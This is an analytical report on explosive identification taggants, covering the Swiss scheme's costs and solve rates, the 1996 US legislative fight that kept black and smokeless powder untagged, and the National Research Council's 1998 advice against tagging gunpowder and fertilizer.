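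Each code covers about half a year of one manufacturer's output, so a match with explosive from a suspect's cellar is weak evidence against a quarry worker who handles the product every day. It is stronger evidence against someone with no licence and no lawful reason to own explosives, and most Swiss people fall into this second group because of the licensing rules.

### What the taggants cost

At the dynamite factory that the American visitors toured, taggants added about 0.13 francs to the cost of a kilogram of explosive. The factory said this raised the price of dynamite, which sold for 2 to 4 francs a kilogram, by about 5 percent. It gave a figure of 13 percent for ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, which sold for 1 to 2 francs, but that is correct only at the 1-franc price. At 2 francs, the increase is 6.5 percent. Across all tagged explosives, the Swiss reported an increase of about 10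 percent and never more than 20.

Labour was a small part of the cost, since tagging the dynamite took about three hours every two months. The particles cost more, and Microtrace gave no discount for large orders. The smallest order it accepted was 3.75 kilograms, which at the usual dose is enough to tag 15 tons of explosive. A manufacturer that wanted a separate code for a batch of one or two tons would have had to buy far more particles than it needed.

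At 0.13 francs a kilogram, tagging all of the country's 4,000 to 5,000 tons of explosives a year would have cost 520,000 to 650,000 francs. The particles actually cost less, because explosives mixed on site were exempt, but this estimate excludes laboratory work and record keeping. The Swiss attributed no safety problems to the taggants, and the National Research Council's gunpowder committee noted that manufacturers had put them in black blasting powder for almost 20 years without incident.

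### The solve rates

The Swiss Federal Attorney's office supplied the figures for 1984 to 1994 that supporters of taggants find most persuasive.

| Cases, 1984–1994 | Number | Solved | Percent solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| With taggants | 63 | 28 | 44.4 |
| Without taggants | 191 | 31 | 16.2 |
| Total as published | 254 | 54 | 21.3 |

The published total of solved cases is 54, but 28 and 31 add up to 59. The accompanying text in the National Research Council's account instead gives 23 bombings and 31 safe-breakings, which do add up to 54. But it describes all of these as solved cases with tagged explosives, which cannot be right, because 54 out of 63 would be 86 percent. The text also counts 258 incidents (187 with improvised bombs and 71 safe-breakings), while the table has 254.

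The inconsistency does not remove the gap. If the total of 54 and the 28 tagged cases are correct, the police solved 26 untagged cases, or 13.6 percent. If the total and the 31 untagged cases are correct, they solved 23 tagged cases, or 36.5 percent, and the gap is still more than 20 percentage points. A standard calculation of sampling error gives a 95 percent range for the gap of 15 to 42 points with the published figures and 7 to 33 points with the second correction. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap in either case.

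Police solved 28 of the 63 tagged cases. At the rate for untagged cases, they would have solved about 10. If the taggants caused the whole difference, they helped solve about 18 extra cases in a decade, or fewer than two a year, and each extra solved case would have cost explosives users up to about 370,000 francs in higher prices. This estimate leaves out any crimes that the taggants deterred, but there are several reasons to doubt that they were responsible for all the extra solved cases.

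The most serious is the type of crime. The total of 54 makes most sense if the 23 bombings and 31 safe-breakings were all the solved cases of each type, with and without taggants. On that reading, the police solved 31 of 71 safe-breakings, or 44 percent, but only 23 of 187 bombings, or 12 percent. The gap between tagged and untagged explosives is almost the same. If all 63 tagged cases had been safe-breakings, a 44 percent solve rate would give 27 or 28 solved cases, and the table has 28. The tagged cases were probably not all safe-breakings, and the figures do not show how many were. Safe-breakings may also have had a high solve rate partly because the burglars used tagged explosives. But a difference between burglars and bombers could produce most of the gap even if taggants had never helped to solve a case.

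The tagged and untagged cases also involved different offenders and explosives. Tagged explosive comes from the licensed trade, so someone either bought it under their own name or stole it from a locked store, and police can investigate the purchase or burglary. The untagged group included people who blew up mailboxes with fireworks, a crime that leaves few leads and rarely justifies a long inquiry. It would also have included any attackers who brought explosives from abroad. The Swiss readily admitted that their taggants could not have stopped the foreign terrorist groups of the 1970s, whose explosives came from the countries that sponsored them.

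The way the laboratory sorted cases may also have widened the gap. It counted a case as tagged only if examiners recovered enough particles, which is more likely when police seal off the scene promptly and specialists search it. A careful search also finds fingerprints, timer parts and tool marks. Poorly preserved scenes would tend to end up in the untagged group, where other evidence would also be poor. The meaning of "solved" is uncertain too. The National Research Council's appendix refers to cases successfully resolved, while its chapter on taggants refers to higher conviction rates, a stricter standard.

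Licensing and storage rules also complicate the comparison. All the cases date from after 1980, so they all occurred under the new controls, but those controls apply mainly to the explosives that must contain taggants. When a code led the police to a buyer, the sales records also helped, and the figures cannot separate the effect of the taggants from that of the records.

The longer trend is also weak evidence that taggants helped. The Swiss told their visitors that high-profile bombings had fallen to zero after the new rules came in. The fall was not immediate, since an Armenian separatist group set off four bombs in four Swiss cities in July 1981. Bombings also declined in nearby countries, none of which required taggants. The National Research Council attributed the favourable trend to political changes in that part of Europe and, to some extent, to the combined Swiss controls on licences,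 storage and tagging.

A fairer test would compare similar crimes involving the same type of explosive. Switzerland recorded suitable cases between 1989 and 1994, 10 with tagged dynamite and 21 with untagged. If the police had solved a much larger share of the tagged cases, that would have been better evidence for taggants than the overall gap, but the published table does not show how many they solved in either group.

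### The explosives bombers used

The same table lists the materials used in Swiss cases from 1989 to 1994. Fireworks and similar devices account for 74 entries, black powder for 62, dynamite for 31, improvised chemical mixtures for 23, and military explosives, including grenades, for 19. The other 12 are smokeless powder, blasting agents and flammable liquids. These entries add up to 221, but the table's row for total bombings adds up to only 86, so the shares are only a rough guide.

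Although the scheme covered black powder, 61 of the 62 black powder cases involved untagged powder. Some of it could have been homemade or old stock, but most was presumably sporting powder, which the law exempts. Across all materials, the table records taggants in only 11 of 221 entries, or 5 percent.

Easier access is a simpler explanation for bombers' choice of sporting powder than a wish to avoid taggants. Blasting powder required a course, an examination, a licence and police approval for each purchase. Sporting powder required no licence, and the shop could ask for a name and address but not for proof of identity. Even someone who had never heard of taggants would have had good reason to choose it. The figures are therefore weak evidence about whether taggants deter anyone. They suggest, however, that a government that tags only the tightly controlled explosives will find its taggants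 in few bombs.

The table also lists the dynamite as untagged in 21 of the 31 dynamite cases, although manufacturers had been adding taggants for at least eight years. Some of the dynamite may have been old stock or come from abroad, and in other cases the laboratory may have found fewer than ten particles. The table doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

The 11 tagged cases after 1988 are also hard to reconcile with the 63 in the solve-rate table. If both tables count the same kind of event, more than 50 of the 63 must date from 1984 to 1988. That would fit the decline of safe-breaking with explosives, which stopped as makers no longer put keyholes in safes. It would also strengthen the suspicion that burglaries explain much of the high solve rate.

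### What the police thought, and what they wanted changed

The Swiss police supported the scheme and found taggants especially useful for identifying stolen explosives and for connecting a series of bombings by the same domestic offender. A simple solve rate is a poor measure of these benefits. When a code links four explosions, police can combine the evidence from four weak inquiries into a stronger case. A code in recovered dynamite can help them establish where it was stolen before anyone has built a bomb.

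Swiss officials still held this view nine years later. In August 2006, after British police announced that they had discovered a plot to blow up airliners, the European Union's justice commissioner, Franco Frattini, wanted taggants to be the main subject of a conference on terrorism. In swissinfo's *Swiss explosives tracing attracts EU interest*, Claude Müller, a spokesman for the Swiss federal police, called the marks "an important part of the mosaic of police work". He said they could not identify an offender by themselves, but the odds of success were much lower without them. Gunter Schwarz, a Swiss explosives expert, warned that terrorists operate outside the legal trade and would look for explosives elsewhere. Müller's opinion has some weight because it reflects long experience with real cases, but the police were not neutral judges of their own system.

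The forensic scientists' first request in 1997 was for cheaper taggants, so that manufacturers could double the dose in ammonium nitrate explosives to 0.05 percent. They thought the existing dose was barely enough for recovery after a blast. At the prices of the time, doubling it would have raised the cost of the taggants from about 13 to about 26 percent of the price of the cheapest product. The scientists also wanted manufacturers to change codes every three months instead of every six, which would have roughly halved the amount of explosive that shares a code.

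Other requests concerned materials the scheme did not yet cover. The scientists wanted a taggant for detonating cord that would survive the explosion, since the coloured threads then woven into the cord never did. They were also willing to consider identification taggants for military explosives. They were open to new ways of tagging gunpowder, but when their visitors asked whether they would like taggants in sporting black powder, they said no, mainly because of technical problems.

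The scientists also asked for better records, including a chain of custody from distributors and a 15-year retention period for manufacturers and sellers. Switzerland has since met part of this request by a different method, a unique code on each package of explosives. According to SEFRI's *Traçabilité des matières explosives* (2013), a guide from the government secretariat then responsible for blasting training, companies and large users had until April 2015 to start recording these codes, and must keep the records for ten years. Small users do not have to keep any records.

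## Why did the United States not tag black and smokeless powder?

Gun owners' groups and their allies in Congress kept black and smokeless powder out of the taggant provisions of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. Later that year Congress ordered a separate scientific study of the two powders. The National Research Council committee that did the study advised in 1998 against tagging them for the time being. Bombs made with these powders killed fewer than ten people a year, and nobody had fully tested a taggant in them.

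### From Oklahoma City to the 1996 Act

After the Oklahoma City bombing of 19 April 1995, President Clinton asked Congress to require taggants in explosives as part of a five-year, $1.5 billion plan against domestic terrorism. In June the Senate voted 90 to 0 for a taggant amendment by Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat from California. It would have given the Treasury 18 months to study tagging and another six to issue rules for dynamite and other commercial explosives.

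*Bomb Bill Rider Exempts Black Powder*, Gray's New York Times report of the vote, says that Feinstein agreed to exempt gunpowder to win Republican support. Republicans and the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun owners' lobby, had opposed including it. She also had little time to bargain, because Bob Dole, the Republican majority leader, was threatening to withdraw the whole bill if debate on the Democrats' 67 amendments ran past his deadline, and survivors of the bombing were calling for quick action.

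The bill met more resistance in the House of Representatives, which weakened it in March 1996 with an amendment by Robert Barr, a Georgia Republican. Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, had warned, "If the Barr amendment passes, we eviscerate the bill." A Democrat later read his words back to the House, according to the Congressional Record (1996). Salon (1996) reported that the NRA led the lobbying in March against even a study of taggants in the powders.

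Negotiators from the two chambers then restored Feinstein's provision, but they excluded black and smokeless powder from the study as well as from any rule. Feinstein voted for the bill but complained about the exclusion. In the Congressional Record for 16 April 1996, she blamed the NRA and marvelled that an organisation could successfully say "we will not even study the impact of tagging black powder".

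The reason for fighting a mere study becomes clearer from the text of the law, which the National Research Council's *Marking, Rendering Inert, and Licensing of Explosive Materials* (1997) reprints. Section 732 gave the Treasury twelve months to study the tagging of other explosives. The Treasury could then propose rules if the study showed that taggants

- posed no risk to human life or safety,
- would substantially help investigators,
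- did not substantially impair the explosive,
- did no substantial harm to the environment, and
- did not cost more than they were worth.

Those rules would take effect 270 days later unless Congress passed an Act to change or stop them. A study that included gunpowder could therefore have led to compulsory tagging without another vote in Congress.

Even the exemption worried some gun owners. The Act also made it an offence to transfer explosive materials with reasonable cause to believe that they would be used in a violent crime. Gun Owners of America's *Fact Sheet* argued that Congress would not have needed to exempt powder unless it could count as an explosive, so a hostile judge might apply this offence to ammunition.

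### After the Atlanta bomb

On 27 July 1996 a pipe bomb at the Atlanta Olympics killed one person and injured more than a hundred. Two days later President Clinton proposed a six-month, $25 million Treasury study of taggants. If taggants proved safe, the Treasury would then make them compulsory in every kind of explosive, gunpowder included. The next day he said he was willing to put the issue aside if lawmakers could not agree. The Congressional Record (1996) reprints a Wall Street Journal article about the dispute by John Fialka and a Daily News column by Jim Dwyer. According to Dwyer's source at a White House meeting, the Republican leaders would not yield on black powder.

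On 2 August the House took up a milder proposal in H.R. 3953. An expert body outside the executive branch would have studied taggants in the two powders for a year, and a favourable result could have led only to recommendations for legislation. The version that became law was part of a spending act of 30 September. It required the Treasury to hire the National Academy of Sciences, whose research arm is the National Research Council, for a study by an independent panel of five experts. This study also gave the Treasury no power to issue rules for gunpowder.

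Both sides claimed credit for the independent study. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1996) praised Clinton and Feinstein for choosing the academy, which overcame objections about who would run the study. NRA-ILA's *Taggants And Gun Powders* (1999), from the NRA's lobbying arm, states that the NRA "fought hard" for an independent study. This is compatible with Feinstein's account of April, because the NRA had opposed a study that the Treasury would run and could turn into a rule, but supported one by outside scientists who could only advise.

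The terms of the study reflected the gun owners' concerns. The panel had to examine a broad sample of all available powders, including their use by people who load their own ammunition, and consider how taggants would affect demand for ammunition. It also had to judge how easily terrorists could evade the taggants. Congress first allowed twelve months for the study. The US Code note on govinfo, the government's publishing site, gives two years, presumably because of an amendment passed in October 1997.

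### The toll of powder bombs

Supporters of tagging argued that it would help catch and deter bombers. Feinstein compared a taggant to a car's number plate and thought that tagged explosives could have halved the 18-year hunt for the Unabomber, a serial bomber who killed three people. She gave no evidence for that estimate. Charles Schumer, a Democratic congressman from New York, thought that tagged powder would have been "a real deterrent" to the Atlanta bomber, but this claim can't be tested.

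Dwyer wrote that black powder was the explosive in more than half of the bombs the federal agency ATF investigated. He named no source, and a count of bombs does not show how many people they hurt. The 1998 committee estimated that bombs containing black or smokeless powder caused fewer than 10 deaths and 100 injuries a year.

According to *Identification*, the chapter on identification taggants in the National Research Council's powder study, more than 90 percent of the deaths and 80 percent of the injuries from pipe bombs containing these powders occurred in places that normally have no security screening. This favours identification taggants over detection markers, which are of little use where nobody is operating a detector.

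### What unburned powder already reveals

A taggant is useful only to the extent that it adds to the evidence investigators already have, and a pipe bomb usually leaves a good deal of evidence. If the bomb contained smokeless powder, examiners almost always find unburned grains. They measure the grains, note whether they are balls, tubes or disks, analyse additives such as stabilisers, and compare the results with ATF and FBI databases. The two agencies' laboratories could identify the type of powder in most cases.

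Black powder leaves unburned grains less often than smokeless powder does. But much of what it produces when it burns is solid, so it nearly always leaves a characteristic residue unless water has washed the residue away. When unburned grains remain, their size is the main clue to which product they came from. The committee rated what a laboratory could learn from unburned powder of each kind and how much a taggant would add.

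| Question | Smokeless powder | Black powder | Added value of a taggant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of powder is it? | Readily identifiable | Readily identifiable | Low |
| Who made it? | High | Moderate | Moderate for black powder, lower for smokeless |
| Which product line is it? | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high |

These ratings are expert judgments. Neither ATF nor the FBI kept statistics on how many bombings they solved, so the committee had no baseline for calculating any improvement. It did rate a taggant's potential value as high where all the powder had burned and the taggant survived, but it considered that unlikely, especially with smokeless powder.

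Taggants add the most information once the product line is known. Unburned grains alone rarely identify a particular batch or connect the bomb to a particular person, but a taggant whose code changes regularly can help with both. The laboratory would still have to do its ordinary analysis, because the committee thought American courts would very probably want it as a check against claims of contamination.

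A better database could close some of the remaining gaps without taggants. Both agencies' databases were incomplete, and when a sample matched nothing in them, investigators could lose time visiting manufacturers for help. The committee recommended a single national database, with manufacturers systematically supplying samples. This would make it easier to identify the maker and the product line, but not the batch.

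### Red, green and blue dots

Some American shooters were already buying marked powder. Alliant Techsystems dyes some of the grains in three of its smokeless powders, Red Dot, Green Dot and Blue Dot, so that people who load their own ammunition can see which product is in the machine. Bomb investigators who find a red grain in the debris can also identify the manufacturer and product line at once, and forensic experts told the committee that this sometimes eliminated hundreds of other powders.

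The dyed grains avoid most of the difficulties of plastic chips. They are made of propellant, and the dye does not measurably affect how the powder performs in a gun. The colour stays the same from year to year, so the factory does not have to clean out one code before starting the next. The dyed grains are also useful to customers, and shops do not have to record buyers' names.

Investigators learn very little from the red dots. Every can of Red Dot contains the same mark regardless of when it was sold, so they cannot use a red grain to tell one buyer's powder from another's. The grain may still narrow an inquiry. If a suspect bought Red Dot shortly before a bombing, the purchase could help police get a search warrant. The dots show that gunpowder can carry a mark without harming the ammunition, but not that a foreign particle added to the powder would be equally harmless.

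### Safety and the performance of ammunition

About three million hunters and marksmen bought powder in bulk, and Tom Wyld, a spokesman for the NRA, objected that tagging it meant "introducing hazards into the homes of millions of Americans". He also told the Wall Street Journal that taggants could cause a "catastrophic failure" in some guns. Richard Livesay, who invented the plastic chip, replied that there was no reliable evidence that taggants were unsafe. A lawyer for Microtrace knew of no case of taggants causing a premature explosion.

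The evidence on black powder favoured Livesay. The tests that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed in 1980 had found no incompatibility, and the chips had no record of problems in Swiss blasting powder. The chip is also softer and less abrasive than the ingredients of black powder, which matters because friction can set off an explosion during manufacture.

Tagging smokeless powder raised more safety questions. The chip is harder and more abrasive than the powder's main components, and earlier tests had given one adverse result, with a brand called Herco. No manufacturer had used the chips in regular production, so the lack of accidents was weak evidence of safety. Smokeless powders also contain 5 to 10 ingredients each, so a good result with one would not show that the others were safe to tag.

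The effect on ammunition was just as uncertain. Marksmen need every cartridge to burn the same way, and the committee found little information on how taggants would affect this. Shooters also stand close to the burning powder and may breathe its fumes, while quarry crews are well away from the blast. The NRA therefore had good reason to demand tests, but no evidence that taggants would make guns fail.

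Congress itself was responsible for much of the uncertainty. ATF's *Progress Report*, published in 1997, quotes a clause that appeared intermittently in the agency's budget between 1980 and 1993 and barred it from spending money on taggant research. Not ordering tagging in 1996 was reasonable because the tests had not been done, but that was a poor reason to oppose a study, which was the way to get them done.

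### The cost of the taggants

J. Christopher Ronay, president of the Institute of Makers of Explosives, the industry's trade association, warned of a "hidden tax" of $700 million a year on mining and quarrying. This was the best-known figure in the dispute over cost, but it had little to do with gunpowder, because mines and quarries use blasting explosives, which the United States produces in billions of pounds.

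For powder, the committee worked through an example with an output of 6 million pounds a year. The cost of the taggant in a pound of powder is

dose × price per pound of taggant

The committee's totals imply a dose of 0.025 to 0.05 percent by weight and a price of $200 to $1,000 per pound of taggant. Tagging would then add between $0.05 (0.00025 × $200) and $0.50 (0.0005 × $1,000) to the cost of a pound of powder. For a one-pound can that sells for $15, that is an increase of about 0.3 to 3 percent.

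| Code changes | Powder sharing one code (pounds) | Taggant cost per code | Taggant cost per pound of powder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 6,000,000 | $300,000–3,000,000 | $0.05–0.50 |
| Every month | 500,000 | $25,000–250,000 | $0.05–0.50 |
| Every day | 24,000 | $1,200–12,000 | $0.05–0.50 |
| Every lot | 10,000 | $1,000–5,000 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Every shift | 8,000 | $1,000–5,000 | $0.125–0.625 |

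If a manufacturer changes the code every day instead of every year, a match becomes 250 times more specific. This adds nothing to the cost of the particles, because the manufacturer uses the same total amount. The cost per pound rises only for very small runs, where the figures are consistent with a minimum order of five pounds of taggant, more than a single shift would need.

The lower end of the range seems realistic, given Swiss prices. A Swiss maker of black blasting powder paid 550 francs per kilogram for its taggants, or about $180 a pound. It used a dose of 0.025 percent, so the taggants cost about 4.5 cents per pound of powder. In other Swiss explosives, the taggants cost 8 or 16 cents per pound of explosive, depending on the grade.

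However, the example covers only the particles, not new equipment, cleaning, lost production time, administration or sales records, and the committee had no American trial from which to estimate those costs. It thought cleaning alone could be a significant cost if codes changed often, and that an excessively expensive system might put some powder companies out of business. The price of the taggants was therefore a weak objection, but whether the other costs were too high remained unresolved.

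### How reused powder mixes the codes

When powder is left over or fails a test, workers at powder factories return it to the start of the process, where it becomes part of a later batch. This is called rework. If the powder contains taggants, the later batch will contain the old codes too.

Suppose that a tenth of each batch is rework from the batch before, and that the factory adds taggants only to the fresh material. After a change of code, about 10 percent of the particles in the first batch have the old code, and about 1 percent in the second. If the code changes every few months, the old particles soon become negligible. But if it changes with every batch, a can of powder would contain about 90 percent current particles, 9 percent from the previous batch and nearly 1 percent from the one before that. An examiner could still read each particle, but it would be harder to tell which code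 belonged to the can if only a few particles were recovered from a bomb scene.

A factory can prevent this by keeping rework separate, cleaning its machinery at each code change or destroying the surplus, all of which cost money. Two companies that supply Swiss users handle rework differently. Poudrerie d'Aubonne tags about 40 metric tons of black powder a year and changes the code every 15 tons. It takes no special precautions with rework and reported no difficulties. Kemijska Industrija Kamnik, a Slovenian company that tags about 25 tons a year, burns its rejected powder to avoid mixing codes, which it said raised its production costs.

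Another solution the committee described was for the manufacturer to add taggant particles about 5 microns across to each can as it was filled, or just afterwards. At a dose of 0.02 percent, a powder grain 500 microns across would carry about 200 of them. The particles would not get into the factory's rework, and each can could in theory have its own code. Research was still needed on whether the particles would spread evenly, stay attached, survive an explosion and leave the ammunition unaffected.

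### The fear of a register

Larry Pratt, executive director of Gun Owners of America, considered taggants a hidden form of gun registration that would not stop terrorists. "We need to be registering politicians, not citizens," he told the Wall Street Journal.

Pratt was right that tracing powder to a buyer, unlike matching two samples, would require a list of buyers. A bill already before Congress, *H.R. 43*, the Bombing Prevention Act, was a step toward such a list, with a section on requirements for buying black and smokeless powder. Its sponsor, Louise Slaughter, a Democrat from New York, urged the House to support it four days after the Atlanta bomb.

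The 1998 committee also discussed a national rule that customers sign for their powder. It acknowledged the privacy of lawful buyers and pointed out that people already give their details when they collect prescription medicine. Such a register would list powder buyers, many of whom presumably own guns, but not their guns. Shops could keep the records instead of sending them to a central office. These safeguards might not reassure someone who expects the government to collect the lists later, and laboratory tests could not settle that disagreement.

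The claim that taggants would not stop terrorists also had some support. Ronay, who had headed the FBI's explosives unit, told an academy panel that "identification taggants will not deter terrorism". The committee agreed that bombers could evade identification taggants, but it saw them mainly as a way to catch and convict bombers. Many bombers who use gunpowder are not sophisticated terrorists, and the committee counted very few terrorist incidents among the bombings it considered.

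### The recommendation of 1998

The committee recommended against requiring manufacturers to put identification taggants in black and smokeless powder "at the present time". It would support tagging only if three conditions were met: powder bombings were frequent and severe enough to justify it, thorough tests had shown the taggants to be safe and effective, and the benefits to society outweighed the costs. It concluded that the first two had not been met. It also judged the benefits too small to justify the costs at the existing level of bombing, although it lacked the data for a numerical comparison.

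That judgment depends heavily on the costs the committee could not measure. If the particles were the only expense, tagging 6 million pounds of powder would cost at most $3 million a year, and preventing even a few deaths might justify that. But a taggant saves lives only indirectly, when an arrest prevents another bombing or deters someone else, and nobody knew how often that would happen.

The committee also recommended research to develop and test suitable taggants, so that the government would have a usable system if bombings increased. If they did increase, it said, policymakers should consider taggants, better sales records or both. NRA-ILA omits these recommendations from its account of the study. It also writes that no technically feasible taggant system had been found, but the committee found that no system had been fully tested in all types of powder. The committee cited Swiss blasting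 powder and Alliant's dyed grains as signs that some taggants were feasible in some products.

### After the study

Ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, NRA-ILA's *Congressional Debate Coming* (2001) told members to expect attempts to revive old proposals, including taggants in black powder. The US Code note on section 732 lists amendments from 1996 and 1997, and its summary of the section covers studies, hearings and possible regulations, but no requirement to tag gunpowder.

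## Why did the United States not tag fertilizer?

The United States left fertilizer untagged mainly because farmers and miners use huge amounts of a chemical that costs very little. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a National Research Council committee found that taggants could cost more than the cheapest explosives they marked. In 1998 it advised against requiring them in any commercial explosive for the time being. If the threat grew, the committee favoured tagging cap-sensitive explosives, including the small charges that set off large bombs.

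### Why ammonium nitrate came under study

The Oklahoma City bomb, which killed 168 people, contained ammonium nitrate. Bombers had already used or tried to use the chemical at the University of Wisconsin in 1970 and at a tax office in Sacramento in 1990. The 1996 Act therefore required the Treasury to study taggants and also whether manufacturers could make common chemicals inert, meaning unable to explode, and whether the government should control their sale.

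*Rendering Explosive Materials Inert* (1998), a chapter of the National Research Council's report on illegal bombings, rated 19 common chemicals or groups of chemicals on availability, ease of use, cost and past use in bombs. Only ammonium nitrate rated high on all four.

Mining and farming both use large amounts of ammonium nitrate. American producers made about 17.6 billion pounds of it a year, in solid and liquid forms, for all uses. Ammonium nitrate sold to mining companies, which added fuel at the blasting site, made up nearly two-thirds of the American explosives market in 1995. It also made up about 9 percent of all fertilizer used. Mines and farms buy different grades, but a bomber can use either, so an effective rule would have to cover both.

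### What American bombs contained

ATF published figures on the main material, or filler, in bombings and attempted bombings.

| Filler | Incidents, 1976–1995 | Incidents, 1991–1995 | Deaths, 1979–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or smokeless powder | 8,463 | 3,175 | 140 |
| Flammable liquids | 8,075 | 3,399 | 99 |
| Fireworks and photoflash powders | 3,115 | 1,715 | 84 |
| Chemicals | 2,967 | 2,554 | no figure |
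| Dynamite and water gels | 1,791 | 140 | 95 |
| Blasting agents | 161 | 27 | 175 |
| C-4 or TNT | 55 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 1,994 | 586 | 101 |
| Undetermined | 8,705 | 2,588 | no figure |
| Total | 35,326 | 14,199 | 698 |

The figure of 175 deaths for blasting agents is the total minus the other entries. Blasting agents account for about 0.5 percent of the incidents and a quarter of the deaths, but 168 of those deaths occurred in Oklahoma City. Other bombs of this type killed seven people over the 17 years. The case for tagging ammonium nitrate therefore depends on how likely another very large attack is, and the ordinary bombing figures are a poor basis for estimating that.

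ATF's *Study of Marking, Rendering Inert, and Licensing of Explosive Materials*, a later progress report, extends the count to 1996. Commercial high explosives made up 0.9 percent of incidents over five years, and blasting agents 0.2 percent. Because most bombers used something else, ATF urged careful consideration before any order to tag either. This is a good reason to doubt that taggants would solve many cases, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would save lives.

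Tagging all ammonium nitrate would still have missed some of the worst attacks. ATF classed the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, which killed six people and injured 1,042, under "other", a category that includes improvised mixtures.

The bombing data were also incomplete. ATF and the FBI published different totals, and neither kept full records of the common chemicals that bombers used. The National Research Council concluded that the figures were inadequate for a full cost-benefit analysis, so its advice relied on fairly firm prices and a judgment of how dangerous bombings were.

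### The cost per pound and the national bill

The National Research Council's *Taggants for Preblast and Postblast Identification of Explosives* (1998) has a cost table based on the Microtrace particle. The fine grade, 0.18 mm across, cost $326 a pound. At a dose of 0.05 percent by weight, the taggant in a pound of explosive would cost

0.0005 × $326 = $0.163

The coarse grade used in Switzerland cost $180 a pound, or $0.09 per pound of explosive. The fine grade gives investigators five times as many particles for less than twice the price.

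| Price of a pound of untagged explosive | Increase with fine taggant | Increase with coarse taggant |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 163% | 90% |
| $0.15 | 109% | 60% |
| $0.50 | 33% | 18% |
| $1.00 | 16% | 9% |
| $1.50 | 11% | 6% |

The $0.15 row is for ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil, and the $1.50 row is for a premium dynamite. The fine taggant would add 16 cents to the price of either, which would more than double the price of the ammonium nitrate mixture but raise that of the dynamite by only 11 percent. Most American commercial explosives sold for 10 to 15 cents a pound.

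The committee did not calculate a national cost, but list prices allow a rough estimate. The particles needed to tag 5 billion pounds of explosives a year would cost $815 million for the fine grade and $450 million for the coarse grade. The explosives industry's warning of a $700 million "hidden tax" falls between these figures, so it was reasonable for a rule that covered all explosives but far too high for a narrower one. Cap-sensitive explosives made up less than 5 percent of production, or at most 250 million pounds, and tagging them with the fine grade would cost at most about $41 million. ATF put the output of high explosives at only about 88 million pounds, which would reduce the cost to about $14 million.

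Actual prices might have been lower. Microtrace offered to cut the price of a medium grade from $200 to $133 a pound if the country tagged all its cap-sensitive explosives. But none of these totals include the cost of new equipment, extra processing or record keeping.

Tagging fertilizer would have cost far more. At the same dose, the taggant for all 17.6 billion pounds of ammonium nitrate would cost about $2.9 billion a year for the fine grade, or $1.6 billion for the coarse. The committee estimated that the roughly 2,000 small bombs in an ordinary year caused about $8 million in damage. That figure excludes deaths and the rare huge bomb, which were the reasons for considering taggants. The committee thought taggants would probably deter some bombers but knew of no evidence for this.

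Detection markers had a similar problem. According to the National Research Council, the marker DMNB would add at least $0.02 to $0.20 to the price of a pound of explosive, depending on the dose. Its committee thought this cost and the marker's spread through the environment ruled out such markers for all but the most expensive commercial explosives.

### Particles in fields, concrete and glass

The committee believed that every particle design it examined would last indefinitely in the environment. This could be a serious problem for fertilizer, which farmers spread on the ground. If a farmer spread 300 pounds of tagged fertilizer on each acre every year, at a dose of 0.05 percent, each acre would receive 0.15 pounds of plastic a year, or about 450,000 coarse particles. Boots and tyres could carry particles away from the field, so a few particles on a suspect's truck would be weak evidence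 that it had carried a bomb.

The code would also be much less specific than the code in a box of dynamite. Producers ship ammonium nitrate in bulk, in trucks that hold about 20 tons, rail cars that hold 100 and barges that hold 1,500. A barge load with a single code would cover 10,000 acres at the rate in the example. Fertilizer with different codes could also mix in the large buildings where plants store it.

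British officials had another reason to see little value in tagging fertilizer. They told the committee's members in 1997 that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) could get large quantities from sympathetic farmers who had bought it lawfully. This objection applies less to a lone bomber who buys his own fertilizer. According to the National Research Council's *Summary of European Site Visit* (1998), British investigators already recovered ammonium nitrate residue after about half of the bombs that contained it, and the others left plenty of debris from the device.

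Mining companies and their customers also objected to taggants in explosives. Between January and May 1997, the committee received written testimony from the National Mining Association, the National Industrial Sand Association, the Glass Packaging Institute, Johnson Matthey Electronics and the chip maker Intel. They worried that tiny amounts of foreign material from blasting could spoil a mined product. According to the National Research Council, for example, copper-clad wires from detonators can make talc unusable for porcelain tile. Nobody knew whether the iron in the Microtrace particle would cause similar problems in ceramics or in the minerals used to make computer chips.

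A quarry that used a pound of tagged explosive for each ton of rock would, by a rough calculation, leave at most 0.25 parts per million of taggant by weight in the rock, or about 1,500 coarse particles per ton. This would hardly matter in road stone, but it might in a material that has to be extremely pure, although washing, melting or flotation could remove some of the particles during processing. The committee concluded that only tests on real products could settle the question. The American trial of the 1970s had been too short to do so, and Switzerland's experience was little help because the country had virtually no mining industry.

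Concrete could cause the same cross-contamination as gypsum wallboard. Cement makers heat their limestone to temperatures that taggants may not survive, but suppliers only wash the crushed stone that goes into concrete.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association also told the committee that firms would be more willing to accept a scheme, and would carry it out more rigorously, if it required little record keeping. But fewer records would make it harder to trace a code to a buyer.

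### Taggants in court

American courts had two main tests for scientific evidence. Under the older Frye test, a technique had to be generally accepted among the relevant scientists. Federal courts and many others had replaced this with the Daubert test, under which judges considered whether the technique was testable and had been adequately tested, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how widely they accepted it, and whether an authoritative body maintained standards for its use.

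The committee thought that most taggants rested on sound scientific principles, but few had been properly tested, hardly anyone had published on them, and there were no authoritative standards. A court might therefore exclude evidence from most of them under either admissibility test. More research could correct these weaknesses, and even evidence that a court excluded could still give the police a lead.

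Taggants had already contributed to one American conviction. During the trial programme of the late 1970s, manufacturers sold several million pounds of explosives containing the layered plastic chip. In 1979 one of these explosives, a water gel, blew up in a truck in Baltimore and killed the driver. ATF used the taggants to trace the explosive and found that its suspect had bought the same type from a dealer in Charleston, West Virginia. The court sentenced the suspect to 30 years. The federal prosecutor wrote that the case "succeeded largely because of the discovery of taggants at the crime scene".

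The National Research Council reported that people still disagreed about how much the taggants had mattered, though the prosecutor was in a good position to judge. The conviction also came before the Supreme Court set the Daubert test in 1993, so it does not show how a later court would rule. Swiss officials told ATF in 1996 that taggants had been part of the evidence in about 15 prosecutions and that no defendant had challenged them. This record is encouraging, but Swiss courts do not apply the American tests for admitting evidence.

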